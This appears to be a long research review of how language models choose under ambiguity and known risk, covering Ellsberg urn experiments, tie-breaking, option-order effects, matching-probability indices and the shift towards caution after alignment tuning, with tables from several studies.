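In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) measured how language models choose when no answer is better than another. The prompt asked for a random whole number in a range, such as 1 to 30. Ansari computed the probability of each number directly from the models' probabilities for the next piece of text, rather than by counting sampled answers. The study compared 15 base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which developers have trained to follow requests. Ansari measured unevenness as the share of probability that would have to move to make all the numbers equally likely. This share is 0 for a perfectly even choice and about 0.967 for a model that always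 picks the same number out of 30.

All 15 models spread their choices less evenly after tuning. The smallest increase in unevenness was from 0.145 to 0.260, and the largest was from 0.135 to 0.966, in Google's gemma-3-4b. When Ansari started gemma-3-4b's reply with the word "Answer", the tuned version chose 17 with a probability that rounds to 1.000, although the base version had given 17 slightly less than an equal share. Other tuned models favoured other numbers. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B favoured 17, but the tuned version chose 15 with a probability of 0.993.

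Nothing in the request made 17 a better answer than 16. Similarly, a model that always chooses urn A may be indifferent between the urns. If a base model chose urn A 55% of the time and its tuned version chose it every time, tuning might have changed only how the model breaks ties. Ansari's evidence for this is indirect because the study covers only numbers and only models with up to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

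The same doubt arises when the odds are known. Most of the models in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) preferred a sure amount to a gamble with the same expected value, taking the gamble in 10.8% to 38.1% of trials. They may have been risk-averse, or they may have habitually settled ties in favour of the sure amount. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) measures ambiguity aversion as the share of choices for the known urn, which is close to 100% for most of its models. That result is compatible with strong aversion, slight aversion or none.

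A small bonus on the unknown urn can separate these cases. If urn B pays $101 and urn A pays $100, an indifferent model should choose urn B for either colour. The bonus must be small, because a large one can also lead a mildly ambiguity-averse model to choose urn B. For example, with urn C from the previous section, which holds between 30 and 70 red balls, the maxmin agent would keep choosing urn A until urn C paid about $167. The smooth agent with the square-root φ would switch at just over $104, so a $5 bonus would make it look neutral. The researcher should also offer two urns with identical known contents, one of which pays $101. A model that doesn't choose the urn with the extra dollar is ignoring small differences in the prize, so its choices in the bonus test are uninformative.

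### Option order and randomness

A model that always picks the first option will appear perfectly ambiguity-averse if every question describes the known urn first. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, noticed a position bias in preliminary runs with language models and therefore presented each later problem three times with the options in different positions. Even when the order is shuffled, the average can mislead. Suppose a model chooses the known urn every time it comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second. The average of 70% looks like moderate aversion, but the model chooses the unknown urn 60% of the time when that urn comes first. Reporting the two orders separately would show this.

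Repeating a question doesn't always add evidence. Most models have a temperature setting, which controls how randomly they choose each word. At zero the model always produces the most probable continuation, so a hundred identical answers amount to a single observation. Ansari ran many of the models on two computers that stored numbers in different formats. With the equivalent of zero temperature, the two computers gave different numbers in 8 of 125 conditions. Ansari attributes such disagreements to rounding differences between nearly tied answers. A model close to indifference could therefore choose urn A every time on one machine and urn B every time on another. Varying the wording and the amounts gives more information than asking the same question again.

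### Recognising the puzzle

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) tests language models with Ellsberg's original question. That question probably appears many times in their training data, often with the typical human answer and an argument that this answer is irrational. A model might therefore look averse to ambiguity because it repeats the human answer, or neutral because it repeats the argument.

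Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, found that models copy biases they read about. They studied loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B read the abstract of one of three reviews, which estimated that people weigh losses 1.96, 1.31 or 1.07 times as heavily as gains, and then accepted or rejected a series of bets on a coin toss. The models showed more loss aversion when the abstract reported more, even though the material described loss aversion as a bias. However, the abstract was in the prompt, with instructions to use only the information provided. The result makes recall from training data a more plausible explanation for urn choices, but does not test it.

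A disguised version of the puzzle removes the familiar words and numbers. Yechiam and Tarabeih invented two currencies, the Tenit and the Tana, for some of their experiments, so the models could learn about people's preferences between them only from the prompt, not from training data. A researcher could also replace the urns with two batches of seeds, one with a known share of red-flowering plants and one with an unknown share. A lookalike puzzle changes the odds so that the typical answer is wrong. Suppose red wins, urn A offers a 50% chance of red, and urn B is known only to hold at least 60 red balls out of 100. Even a maxmin agent should choose urn B, because its worst case there is a 60% chance. A model that still chooses urn A is probably following the form of the puzzle rather than the odds.

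Disguising the puzzle can make a model's choices harder to interpret. Red and black are interchangeable in the original puzzle, so a neutral agent should think them equally likely. The researcher can't assume this about plants, software failures or other events that a model may have real beliefs about.

### Matching probabilities and two indices

Matching probabilities help with this problem. To find one, the researcher has the model choose between an ambiguous bet and a known chance of the same prize. If the model takes a known 50% chance, the researcher lowers it to 25%. If the model now prefers the ambiguous bet, the researcher tries a chance between 25% and 50%, and keeps narrowing the range in this way. If the model's answers vary, the researcher can ask several times at each level and look for the known chance that the model takes half the time. In *How much ambiguity aversion?*, Binmore,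 Stewart and Voorhoeve (2012) searched for such points of indifference in human subjects facing Ellsberg's bets.

Both bets have the same prize, so the model's attitude to risk cancels out. A tie also has little effect on the matching probability. A neutral model that always takes the known urn when its chance of winning is exactly 50% will switch to the ambiguous urn when that chance drops to 49%, so its matching probability is still about 50%.

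A low matching probability could still mean that the model thinks the event unlikely. Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events*, found a way to remove beliefs without knowing what they are. Take three events of which exactly one will happen. For a coding agent that is about to install a new library, they could be that the library works, that it fails at once, or that it fails later. The researcher finds six matching probabilities, one for a bet on each event and one for a bet on each pair of events. Let ms be the average for the single events and mc the average for the pairs. The two indices are

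b = 1 − mc − ms (ambiguity aversion),

a = 3 × (1/3 − (mc − ms)) (insensitivity).

A neutral agent's matching probabilities equal its beliefs. Suppose it gives the three events probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, which average 1/3. The pairs then have probabilities of 90%, 70% and 40%, which average 2/3, so both indices are zero. Any other set of beliefs gives the same averages, because the three probabilities always add to 1 and each event belongs to two pairs.

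Now suppose an AI system has ms = 0.25 and mc = 0.50. Then

b = 1 − 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25,

a = 3 × (1/3 − 0.25) = 0.25.

The aversion index is the sum of two shortfalls from the neutral figures. On average, the system treats a bet on a single event as equal to a known 25% chance, about 8 percentage points below neutral, and a bet on a pair of events as equal to a known 50% chance, about 17 points below. It would therefore choose a known option over an ambiguous one even if the known option had a somewhat lower chance of success. An index of 0 means no aversion on average, a negative index means ambiguity seeking, and the maximum is 1.

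The insensitivity index, a, measures how weakly the system responds to likelihood. Adding a second winning event raises the probability of winning by 1/3 on average, but this system's matching probability rises by only 0.25, three quarters as much. If a were 1, the system would value a bet on one event as much as a bet on two. A coding agent with a = 1 would install the new library as readily when only one of the three outcomes was acceptable as when two were.

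A system can be insensitive to likelihood without being averse to ambiguity. With ms = 0.40 and mc = 0.60, for example, the aversion index b is 0 and the insensitivity index a is 0.4. Such a system overvalues unlikely ambiguous bets and undervalues likely ones, but it could look neutral on a fifty-fifty urn. Baillon and colleagues found that time pressure raised insensitivity in people but left aversion unchanged, so the two indices can also change separately.

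*Belief hedges* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to other sets of events in which unknown beliefs cancel out, and showed that the resulting indices are valid under all the popular theories of ambiguity. But the indices don't show where caution comes from. A maxmin agent that knows only that each of the three events has at least a 25% chance would also have ms = 0.25 and mc = 0.50. Its caution would shrink if it learned more about the events.

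### Why stated probabilities are not enough

An investment experiment in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026) shows that a gap between a model's stated probabilities and its bets does not always reflect an attitude to ambiguity. Asking a model how likely it thinks red is and comparing the answer with its bets would be quicker, but can therefore mislead.

Eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, each played 100 games of six rounds. In every round the model chose between a bond that paid $3 and a stock that either paid or lost $10. A good stock paid 75% of the time and a bad one 25% of the time, and the model had to infer from the payoffs so far which kind it faced. A player who wants the highest average payoff should buy the stock only if the chance that it is good exceeds 80%. After one gain that chance is 75%, so the bond is still better, but after two gains in a row it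 is 90%, so the stock is better.

Before each choice, Zheng showed the models a picture, such as a celebrating athlete or a crying one, and asked what memories it brought to mind. Zheng told them that the picture had nothing to do with the investment, but they still chose the stock 16.8 percentage points more often after positive pictures than after negative ones. The probabilities they stated at the end of each round hardly changed and stayed close to the correct values. The gap remained when Zheng told the models to base their choices on their latest estimates, but it was smaller in the GPT-5 models.

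A researcher who took the stated probabilities as the models' beliefs would have to attribute the pictures' effect to a change in attitude. But when Zheng asked for the probabilities right after showing the picture, the picture changed both the probabilities and the choices. Unrelated training text could also affect investment. A version of GPT-4o mini that Zheng trained on positive restaurant reviews bought the stock 51% of the time, compared with 42% for a version trained on negative ones.

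This problem affects matching probabilities less because they come from choices alone. The two bets being compared also appear in the same prompt, so a picture or phrase that encourages risk-taking in general should affect both about equally.

### How closely choices follow expected utility

Helzner measures something else that could pass for an attitude to ambiguity, namely how consistently a model picks the option with the highest subjective expected utility (SEU). The measure uses a formula known as the softmax rule:

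P(choose r) = exp(α·V(r)) / [exp(α·V(1)) + exp(α·V(2)) + …].

V(r) is the SEU of option r, with utility scaled from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. The sum in the denominator covers every available option. The parameter α is the agent's sensitivity to differences in SEU and is unrelated to the α in alpha-maxmin. Suppose two gambles have values of 0.55 and 0.50. With α = 0 the agent picks at random, with α = 20 it picks the better gamble 73% of the time, and with α = 110 it picks the better gamble 99.6% of the time. If the two values are equal, the agent picks each gamble half the time whatever α is. The rule therefore cannot describe a model that always settles a tie the same way.

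In *From Insurance to Urns* (2026), Helzner applied the measure to two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in two tasks. In one, the model chose which of several insurance claims to send for investigation. In the other, it chose among two to four gambles from a pool of 30, with payoffs from $0 to $3. Eight of the gambles gave the exact number of balls of every colour, twelve set limits on some of the numbers, and ten gave the number for only one colour. The model first wrote an assessment of each claim or gamble. Helzner then used a statistical model to estimate the AI model's beliefs, utilities and α from these assessments and its choices.

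Helzner repeated this at five temperatures to see whether more randomness in the model's text made its choices less consistent. The table shows the estimated change in α for each one-point increase in temperature.

| Model and task | Change in α | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insurance | −24.6 | −52.4 to −6.7 |
| GPT-4o, urns | −38.4 | −72.1 to −10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, insurance | −2.9 | −42.9 to 30.8 |
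| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, urns | −15.0 | −52.2 to 19.6 |

GPT-4o's sensitivity in the urn task fell from about 110 at zero temperature to 52 at a temperature of 1.5. Claude's varied between 53 and 85 with no clear trend, but temperature may still have affected it. Helzner calculates that in the insurance task the experiment could reliably have detected only a change of about 36 or more, which is larger than GPT-4o's change in that task.

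Helzner also describes an extended version of the measure, which adds choices between lotteries with stated probabilities but was not applied to the two language models. This version assumes that α is the same under risk and under uncertainty, because α is meant to capture a single disposition, how carefully an agent acts on differences in expected utility. Helzner calls this a substantive, testable assumption. Insensitivity to ambiguity would violate it. If a system values every ambiguous bet like a known chance three quarters the size of its own estimate, the differences in value between ambiguous bets shrink by a quarter. An α of 100 for known lotteries would then look like an α of 75 for ambiguous ones.

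Helzner says explicitly that even the urn task does not test ambiguity aversion. The statistical model gives every gamble a single set of probabilities, and it can explain an agent's avoidance of ambiguous gambles by assigning it pessimistic beliefs about them. For example, a maxmin agent might treat the bets on red and on black from urn C as each having a 30% chance of winning. These chances add up to only 60%, which should show that they are not ordinary probabilities. But Helzner's method estimates beliefs separately enough for each gamble that it doesn't strictly require the two to add up to 100%, so it could describe the agent as an SEU maximiser with a high α. Any avoidance that pessimistic beliefs can't reproduce would instead lower α and look like noise. Helzner concludes that a real test needs a model with a separate term for the attitude to ambiguity, such as alpha-maxmin.

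## What language models choose when probabilities are missing, vague or sampled

Two research groups have offered language models a choice between betting on an urn with known odds and one with unknown odds, and most of the models chose the known urn almost every time. Neither group used all the checks needed to distinguish ambiguity aversion from beliefs about the unknown urn's contents or from tie-breaking between equally valued bets, so the reason for these choices is uncertain.

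### Ellsberg's two questions, 100 times each

*Behavioral Economics of AI* tested GPT-4, a 2023 model, and three models from 2024, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, on the two-urn problem. A single prompt described urn A, whose mix of colours was known, and urn B, whose mix was unknown. It asked the model to choose an urn first for a bet that paid $20 if the ball was red, then for one that paid $20 if it was black. Each model received the prompt 100 times, and all 400 replies chose urn A for both bets.

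The researchers asked 16 classic questions about choice and judgement, and this was the only one on which all four models gave the typical human answer every time. The models' choices between gambles with known odds varied more.

| Model | Chose urn A for both colours | Took a sure $500 over a 50% chance of $1,000 | Took a 50% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $500 | Accepted an even bet to win $110 or lose $100 |
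|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 100% | 100% | 100% | 34% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 100% | 12% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Gemini usually turned down a small bet that favoured it, while GPT-4 and Llama always accepted it. Llama avoided the gamble on a loss and the other three took it. All four models treated the urns alike, which no one could have guessed from their attitudes to known gambles alone.

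Because the researchers asked about both colours, a fixed belief that urn B holds few red balls cannot explain the result. Suspicion still could, because the instructions told each model to treat the two questions as completely separate. (The second question didn't describe the urns again, however, so the model had to carry them over from the first.)

Urn A came first in both questions, so a habit of picking the first option could have affected the results. The table gives some evidence against this, since all four models chose the sure $500 every time, even though it came second and the gamble had the same expected value. These models therefore don't settle every tie by picking the first option.

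A bigger problem is that both urns paid $20 and the models had no way to answer that the two bets were equally good. The data rule out a neutral model that picked at random, because it would choose urn A for both colours in only about a quarter of its replies. But a neutral model that always broke ties in favour of the known urn would give exactly the recorded answers. A model that had memorised Ellsberg's problem would also give them, since the prompt is close to the original.

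The unanimous answers can also exaggerate how strongly the models leaned towards urn A. The researchers set the temperature to 0.5, which squares the probability of each possible next word and then rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, probabilities of 75% for urn A and 25% for urn B become 0.5625 and 0.0625 when squared, and 90% and 10% after rescaling. The researchers also used a common setting that keeps only the most likely words, adding them in order until they account for more than 90% of the probability. If the temperature is applied first, as it usually is, a model that would otherwise choose urn A more than about 75% of the time will choose it every time.

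The reply format also matters because each model had to choose an urn before writing any reasons. The choice came first, followed by a confidence score and then an explanation of fewer than 50 words.

### Older models, smaller models and advice to be rational

The full study covers twelve models: a main, an older and a smaller model from each of four companies. The researchers counted an answer as human-like if it was irrational by the standard of expected utility and matched what most people choose. Across the six questions about preferences, the four main models gave human-like answers 27 percentage points more often than older models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2, and rational answers 33 points less often than smaller models of the same generation. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers on one of the six questions, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku on three and Claude 3 Opus on four.

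These figures combine the urn problem with questions about known gambles, shopping trips and waiting for money, so they don't show whether ambiguity aversion itself grew. The researchers conjecture that preference training contributed to the overall trend, but all twelve models had some form of it.

To try to make the models more rational, the researchers began one version of the prompt by asking the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses the expected utility framework. Across all twelve models, this raised the share of rational answers to the preference questions by 4.3 points. Asking the model to think of itself as an ordinary retail investor lowered the share by 3.9 points. If the whole 4.3-point gain had come from the urn problem, one of the six questions, about a quarter of the urn answers would have changed.

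The instruction may have little effect on the urns in particular, because a model that gives each colour in urn B a ½ chance is indifferent between the urns. Such a model can follow the instruction perfectly and still give the answer that the researchers count as human-like and irrational.

Longer advice did no better on three questions about known gambles. A four-step procedure for calculating expected utility had no reliable effect. When the researchers instead gave the models a summary of the best-known research on human biases and told them to avoid those mistakes, the share of rational answers was about 29 percentage points lower than with the short rational-investor prompt. This fits Yechiam and Tarabeih's finding that models copy biases they read about, although neither experiment used urns.

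### A risk-neutral model that avoids the unknown urn

*Sparks of Rationality* offers a sharper contrast between the two attitudes. Its detailed results come mainly from Qwen3-4B, a small 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba that can write out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers gave it many choices between a sure amount S and a gamble that paid G with a known probability p. They described its choices with the formula

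P(gamble) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(τ·D + b))], where D = w(p)·G^ρ − S^ρ.

D is the gamble's extra value to the model. The exponent ρ sets the shape of the model's utility for money, and w(p) is the weight it gives to a probability of p. τ measures how sharply its choices respond to differences in value, and b is a constant bias towards or away from gambling. For a risk-neutral agent, ρ is 1 and w(p) is p, so D is the difference in expected value.

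With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-4B came close to this standard. The researchers estimated ρ at about 1 and found that w(p) was nearly a straight line. The model switched abruptly from the sure amount to the gamble at about the point where the gamble became worth more on average. A risk-neutral agent would, for example, take a 10% chance of $100 over a sure $5, because the gamble pays $10 on average. The model also showed little loss aversion in gambles with equal chances of winning one amount or losing another.

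The researchers then offered Qwen3-4B a choice between a bet with a known 50% chance of winning and a matching bet on an unknown mixture. It nearly always took the known bet, as did most of the other models in the study. Taken at face value, its choices are like those of the maxmin agent with linear utility, which values known bets at their average payout and marks down unknown ones. Testing it only on known lotteries would have suggested that it was risk-neutral and would not have revealed its preference for known odds.

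But the urn test measures the size of the attitude much less precisely than the lottery test. The researchers varied the amounts in the lotteries, so they could see how large an advantage the gamble needed before the model took it. In the urn test, the two bets always had the same expected value. Suppose the formula above also applies to urns, with τ equal to 5 per dollar. A model that valued the unknown bet at $1 less than the known one would choose the known bet 99.3% of the time. If the difference were $10, it would choose the known bet practically every time, and an experimenter could hardly tell the two cases apart. A model that valued both bets equally but had a constant lean of 5 towards the known bet would also choose it 99.3% of the time.

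A growing bonus on the unknown urn would at least separate the $1 difference from the $10 one.

The test also doesn't rule out that the model avoided the unknown urn because it expected few winning balls there. The researchers did not check whether the same model still preferred the known urn when the other colour won. They worded the question to give no hint about the mixture, which makes such a belief less reasonable but doesn't show that the model didn't hold it. *Behavioral Economics of AI* includes this check in its two-colour prompt, but for older models that didn't reason before answering.

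Reasoning may fail to remove the preference for the known urn because there is so little to calculate. For a lottery with stated odds, a model can multiply the prize by the probability and compare the result with the sure amount. For the unknown urn, the natural approach is to assume a probability of ½, which gives both urns the same expected value. The model must then choose for some other reason, such as a general preference for more information.

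The usual tests of rationality would not detect the preference either. The researchers checked whether models obeyed four standard axioms of expected utility, and models that reasoned first obeyed them more consistently than models that didn't. But these axioms concern lotteries with known probabilities, so a model could satisfy all four and treat an urn with an unknown mix of balls in any way.

The researchers also tried to change the model's choices by inducing emotions. They either described an emotional character or situation in the prompt, or added a pattern of numbers associated with the emotion to the model's internal activations, the values it computes while processing text. Experiments on people suggest that sadness reduces ambiguity aversion. A sad prompt instead made Qwen3-4B choose the known bet slightly more often, although the rate was already near its maximum. Adding the sadness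 pattern to the activations made the model choose the known bet less often, especially when the prize was large.

With the prompt, the model also reasoned calmly about what someone with the emotion would do, whereas changing the activations made the reasoning itself sound emotional. Neither method gave the model new information about the urn, so something besides information affects its choices there. Its neutrality towards known risks was no more robust. Given a prompt meant to induce fear, the model almost stopped gambling, even when the gamble was worth more than the sure amount.

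### Odds learned from past outcomes

Many choices lie between these extremes. An agent may know limits on the odds, as in some of Helzner's gambles, or it may have a record of past outcomes. Suppose a machine has paid out in 10 of its last 20 plays. A standard 95% confidence interval for its chance of paying out runs from about 30% to 70%, the same limits as for the share of red balls in urn C. A record this short leaves considerable ambiguity. A longer record leaves less, since after 50 payouts in 100 plays the interval runs only from about 40% to 60%.

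In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared how 20 language models choose when given stated odds and when given records like these. They wrote three pairs of options that resemble classic experiments without copying them, so that the models were less likely to have memorised the answers. The models read either the possible payoffs of both options with their probabilities, or a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. The researchers also varied the order of the options, presented the payoffs as gains or as losses, and asked for different kinds of explanation. They gave each version to each model ten times, and 360 people in the United States chose between the same options.

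The researchers compared every model with an imaginary agent that always picks the option with the higher expected payoff. Their main measure was the correlation between the model's choices and the agent's across versions of the question. It is 1 if the two change in exactly the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated. The seven leading models in the study, most of them from 2025, fell into two clear groups.

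| | Reasoning models: GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Conversational models: GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the payoff-maximising agent | 0.86 to 1 | below 0.5 | 0.14 |
| Influence of the order of the options | almost none | strong | closer to the reasoning models |
| Effect of replacing stated odds with past payoffs | somewhat less like the payoff-maximising agent | much less like it | more like it |

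The figure for people is low partly because the researchers chose problems on which people tend to depart from expected payoffs. None of the seven models closely matched human choices; the highest correlation was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Past payoffs had little effect on GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 but a larger effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The conversational models' choices differed considerably when the odds were stated, but became much more alike and closer to human choices when the models had to work from past payoffs.

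To find out why the groups differ, Ge and colleagues compared related versions of open models, whose weights anyone can download. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like a conversational model, while the version its developers had trained for mathematical reasoning was much closer to the payoff-maximising agent. The researchers found the same pattern in Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B and concluded that mathematical training is a key difference. But such training doesn't always make a model good at learning from records. Most of the open reasoning models moved sharply away from the payoff-maximising agent when given past payoffs instead of stated odds. Models with 30 or 32 billion parameters shifted more than those with 7 billion, but the larger models' choices were still closer to the agent's.

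The gap between stated odds and past payoffs does not measure ambiguity aversion, because both options in a pair came in the same form, so the model never chose between a stated chance and one it had to estimate. A model may also be bad at averaging a long list of numbers. Short lists can mislead even a model that averages perfectly, because they can leave out rare outcomes. An outcome with a 5% probability is missing from about 36% of lists of 20 payoffs, but from fewer than 1% of lists of 100.

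A direct test would ask a model to choose between a stated 50% chance of $100 and a machine that has paid $100 in 10 of 20 plays, then repeat the choice with a machine that has paid $100 in 50 of 100. An ambiguity-averse model should prefer the stated chance both times, but less strongly against the longer record. A maxmin agent with linear utility that used each record's confidence interval as its credal set would value the machine at about $30 with the shorter record and $40 with the longer one. A model that avoids records because they are hard to average might instead prefer the stated chance more strongly against the longer record, which has more outcomes to average.

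The order of options may also have affected the urn experiments. *Behavioral Economics of AI* always listed the known urn first, and the 2023 and 2024 models it tested answered without reasoning beforehand. If order affects these models as strongly as it affects the conversational models of 2025, researchers would need to repeat the questions with the unknown urn first before relying on the result. Asking for an explanation could also matter. In the experiments by Ge and colleagues, models were typically closest to the payoff-maximising agent when they had to justify their choice in one sentence, rather than give a mathematical explanation or none.

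### Questions with no usable odds

For some questions, an agent has neither stated odds nor a relevant record of past outcomes. Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, collected 79 such questions in a benchmark called FEH-79. They include forecasts of one-off events, invented situations, open-ended dilemmas, and dealings with others whose behaviour is hard to predict. In one question of this general kind, a hospital has a single ventilator and two patients with identical clinical profiles, a 35-year-old single parent and a 65-year-old senior physician. The model must recommend the most defensible way to decide who gets it.

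Bogdan asked whether longer reasoning helps with such questions, not whether models prefer known odds. The underlying theory concerns an agent unsure how reliable its own prior beliefs are. The agent learns something about the world from each further piece of evidence, but also becomes more committed to a view of its own reliability, which the theory treats as a drawback. Bogdan proves that if the agent takes extreme degrees of reliability seriously enough, it should stop after a limited number of the best pieces of evidence. Under stricter conditions, it should go through the evidence from most to least informative and decide by the first item that favours one option.

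This caution differs from ambiguity aversion in the smooth model, which is a dislike of variation in expected utility. Bogdan's agent incurs a penalty for committing itself, whichever option it chooses, and the theorem depends on that penalty. In ordinary Bayesian theory, an agent that can use further evidence without penalty should never expect that evidence to make its decisions worse.

To test the prediction, Bogdan ran seven models on 45 of the benchmark's questions and controls. Five were open models with between 3 and 32 billion parameters, and two were leading commercial systems. Each model answered every question five times at each of five lengths of reasoning: none, about 3 steps, about 7, about 15, and as many as it liked. That makes 7,875 answers. The analysis used the length that Bogdan had assigned at random, not the number of steps the model actually wrote, because a model may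 write more when a question is harder. In simplified form, the statistical model was

score = β₀ + β₁·steps + β₂·regime + β₃·(steps × regime),

with further terms for differences between models and between questions. "Regime" separates the questions without usable odds from the controls, which have definite answers. A negative β₃ means that longer reasoning helps less, or does more harm, on the questions without usable odds.

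Before collecting the data, Bogdan decided that success would require a probability above 95% that β₃ was negative and a fall in accuracy of more than 6 percentage points. The results met both requirements. Longer reasoning lowered accuracy on the questions without usable odds by an estimated 17.3 points (95% credible interval 7.7 to 25.5), but caused no such fall on the controls. However, accuracy is harder to define for a dilemma like the one about the ventilator than for an arithmetic problem, so the size of the fall depends partly on which answers are scored as good.

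The effect was clearest in the more capable open models. The two commercial systems showed the same tendency, but less conclusively, and the two weakest models showed no loss from longer reasoning or even improved. Reasoning brought Qwen3-4B close to risk neutrality on lotteries whose odds were stated in the question, but Bogdan's results give little reason to expect longer reasoning alone to make up for missing odds.

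## How alignment training changes attitudes to known lotteries

The models that favoured the known urn had already gone through alignment training, so their choices don't show how that training affected them. The evidence is better for gambles with stated odds, where several teams have tested the same model before and after further training. One team trained models to be harmless, helpful and honest, and found that they became more cautious as a side effect, while other teams tried to make models cautious on purpose.

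### Caution after 178 demonstrations

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, worked mainly with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a small 2023 model. They call it their base model, but this report calls it the "starting model" because its developer had already trained it to follow instructions. They tuned it on sample questions with good answers: 58 about harmlessness, 59 about helpfulness and 61 about honesty. In one example, a user asks how to make a bomb, and the good answer is a refusal. They tuned three versions on one set each and a fourth, the fully tuned model, on all 178 examples.

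Ouyang and colleagues then gave each version five tasks, 100 times each. In the main task, the model has $10 and may bet any amount of it on a risky asset. It has a 67% chance of losing its stake. Otherwise, according to the prompt, it will "win two and a half times the amount". Another task offers six gambles, from a sure $28 to an even chance of $2 or $70. The table gives average answers, except in the top row.

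| Task | Starting model | Harmless | Helpful | Honest | Fully tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "risk-averse" when asked, out of 100 | 35 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Own rating of willingness to take risks, 0 to 10 | 6.28 | 6.27 | 7.02 | 6.03 | 4.05 |
| Bet out of $10 | $5.65 | $3.62 | $4.71 | $3.77 | $1.05 |
| Bet out of $100 | $58.75 | $39.02 | $49.35 | $52.70 | $0 |
| Choice among six gambles, 1 (safest) to 6 | 4.50 | 4.05 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
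| Investment in stocks rather than bonds, 0 to 10 | 5.84 | 5.40 | 6.92 | 6.26 | 3.49 |

The fully tuned model is the most cautious, or tied for most cautious, in every row. In an earlier version of the study, *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (2024), that model described itself as "risk-averse" in 98% of its self-descriptions. The starting model's self-descriptions are less certain because two tables in the latest version differ. In one, it never answers "risk-neutral", and in the other, it does so in about 54% of the answers it gives. In both tables, it chooses "risk-averse" less than half the time.

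The versions with one kind of training are harder to describe. The helpful model's answers, for example, don't fit a single attitude to risk. It always called itself risk-averse, yet it rated itself more willing to take risks than the starting model rated itself, and it put more money into stocks. It picked the second-safest of the six gambles every time, but that gamble was always option B in the prompt, so a habit of answering "B" would produce the same result.

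The wording of the $10 task also leaves unclear whether the $2.50 a winner receives for each dollar bet includes the stake. If it doesn't, the average gain is 0.33 × $2.50 − 0.67 × $1, or 15.5 cents per dollar, and a risk-neutral agent should bet everything. If it does, the average loss is 17.5 cents per dollar, and even a risk-neutral agent should bet nothing.

On the first reading, ordinary risk aversion does not easily explain the fully tuned model's bets. An agent whose utility is the square root of its money would bet about $1.29 out of $10, close to the model's $1.05. But it would bet about $12.85 out of $100, and the model bet nothing in all 100 trials. Expected utility theory implies that an agent with a smooth utility curve bets at least a little on any favourable gamble. The model may have read the gamble as unfavourable, or it may have learned to answer "0". The 2024 version of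 the task was no clearer, because its asset had an even chance of doubling the bet or losing it, so a risk-neutral agent was indifferent between all amounts.

### Stocks, bonds and missing probabilities

The stock-or-bond task resembles an actual investment decision more closely, but its prompt states no probabilities. It gives an average yearly return of 9.08% for a stock-market fund, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely returns vary) of 17.93%, and an average of 4.25% for government bonds, with a standard deviation of 1.98%. If the fund's returns followed a bell curve, it would lose money in about 31% of years. Without that assumption, the fund's average and standard deviation are consistent with any chance of a loss from zero to about 80%.

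The task combines risk with ambiguity. It can't measure a preference for known odds, because it gives no odds for either stocks or bonds. Only the fully tuned model clearly moved away from stocks, while the helpful and honest models moved towards them.

### Telling a tuned model to love risk

Ouyang and colleagues also tried to reverse the shift with an instruction. Before the tasks, they told each model that it was a risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse agent. These are the average bets out of $10:

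| Model | Told it is risk-loving | Told it is risk-neutral | Told it is risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | $8.76 | $7.16 | $1.78 |
| Harmless | $9.00 | $4.39 | $0.10 |
| Helpful | $8.62 | $6.85 | $3.92 |
| Honest | $4.01 | $4.10 | $4.33 |
| Fully tuned | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The instruction did not change the fully tuned model's bets, and Ouyang and colleagues conclude that alignment creates a lasting bias towards caution. However, the harmless model followed the instructions more closely than the starting model did. The honest model did not follow them, but it bet about $4 each time, which is not extremely cautious.

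The fully tuned model also kept choosing the second-safest of the six gambles, even when it was told to be risk-averse and could have taken a sure $28. This looks more like a set of fixed answers than a strong dislike of risk. However, its rating of its own willingness to take risks rose from 4.08 under the risk-averse instruction to 6.22 under the risk-loving one. The tuning also reduced the model's accuracy on a test of recognising sentiment in text from 70% to 17%.

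### How far the result extends

Ouyang and colleagues repeated the full tuning on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They compared each model's change in risk-taking with its change on an ethics test, and estimated that a 10% rise in the ethics score lowers risk-taking by 2% to 8%. GPT-4o, which already scored above 90% on the test, hardly changed on either measure.

The estimate draws on thousands of answers but only five models. Gains on the ethics test may also partly come from learning how such questions work, rather than from a change in ethics. Each question offers a good and a bad answer, so guessing gives 50%. Before the tuning, Llama 3.1 8B scored between 49% and 59%, even though Meta had already trained it as an assistant. A version tuned on 178 harmless but unrelated answers would have shown how much of the caution comes from ethical content and how much from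 any narrow training of this kind.

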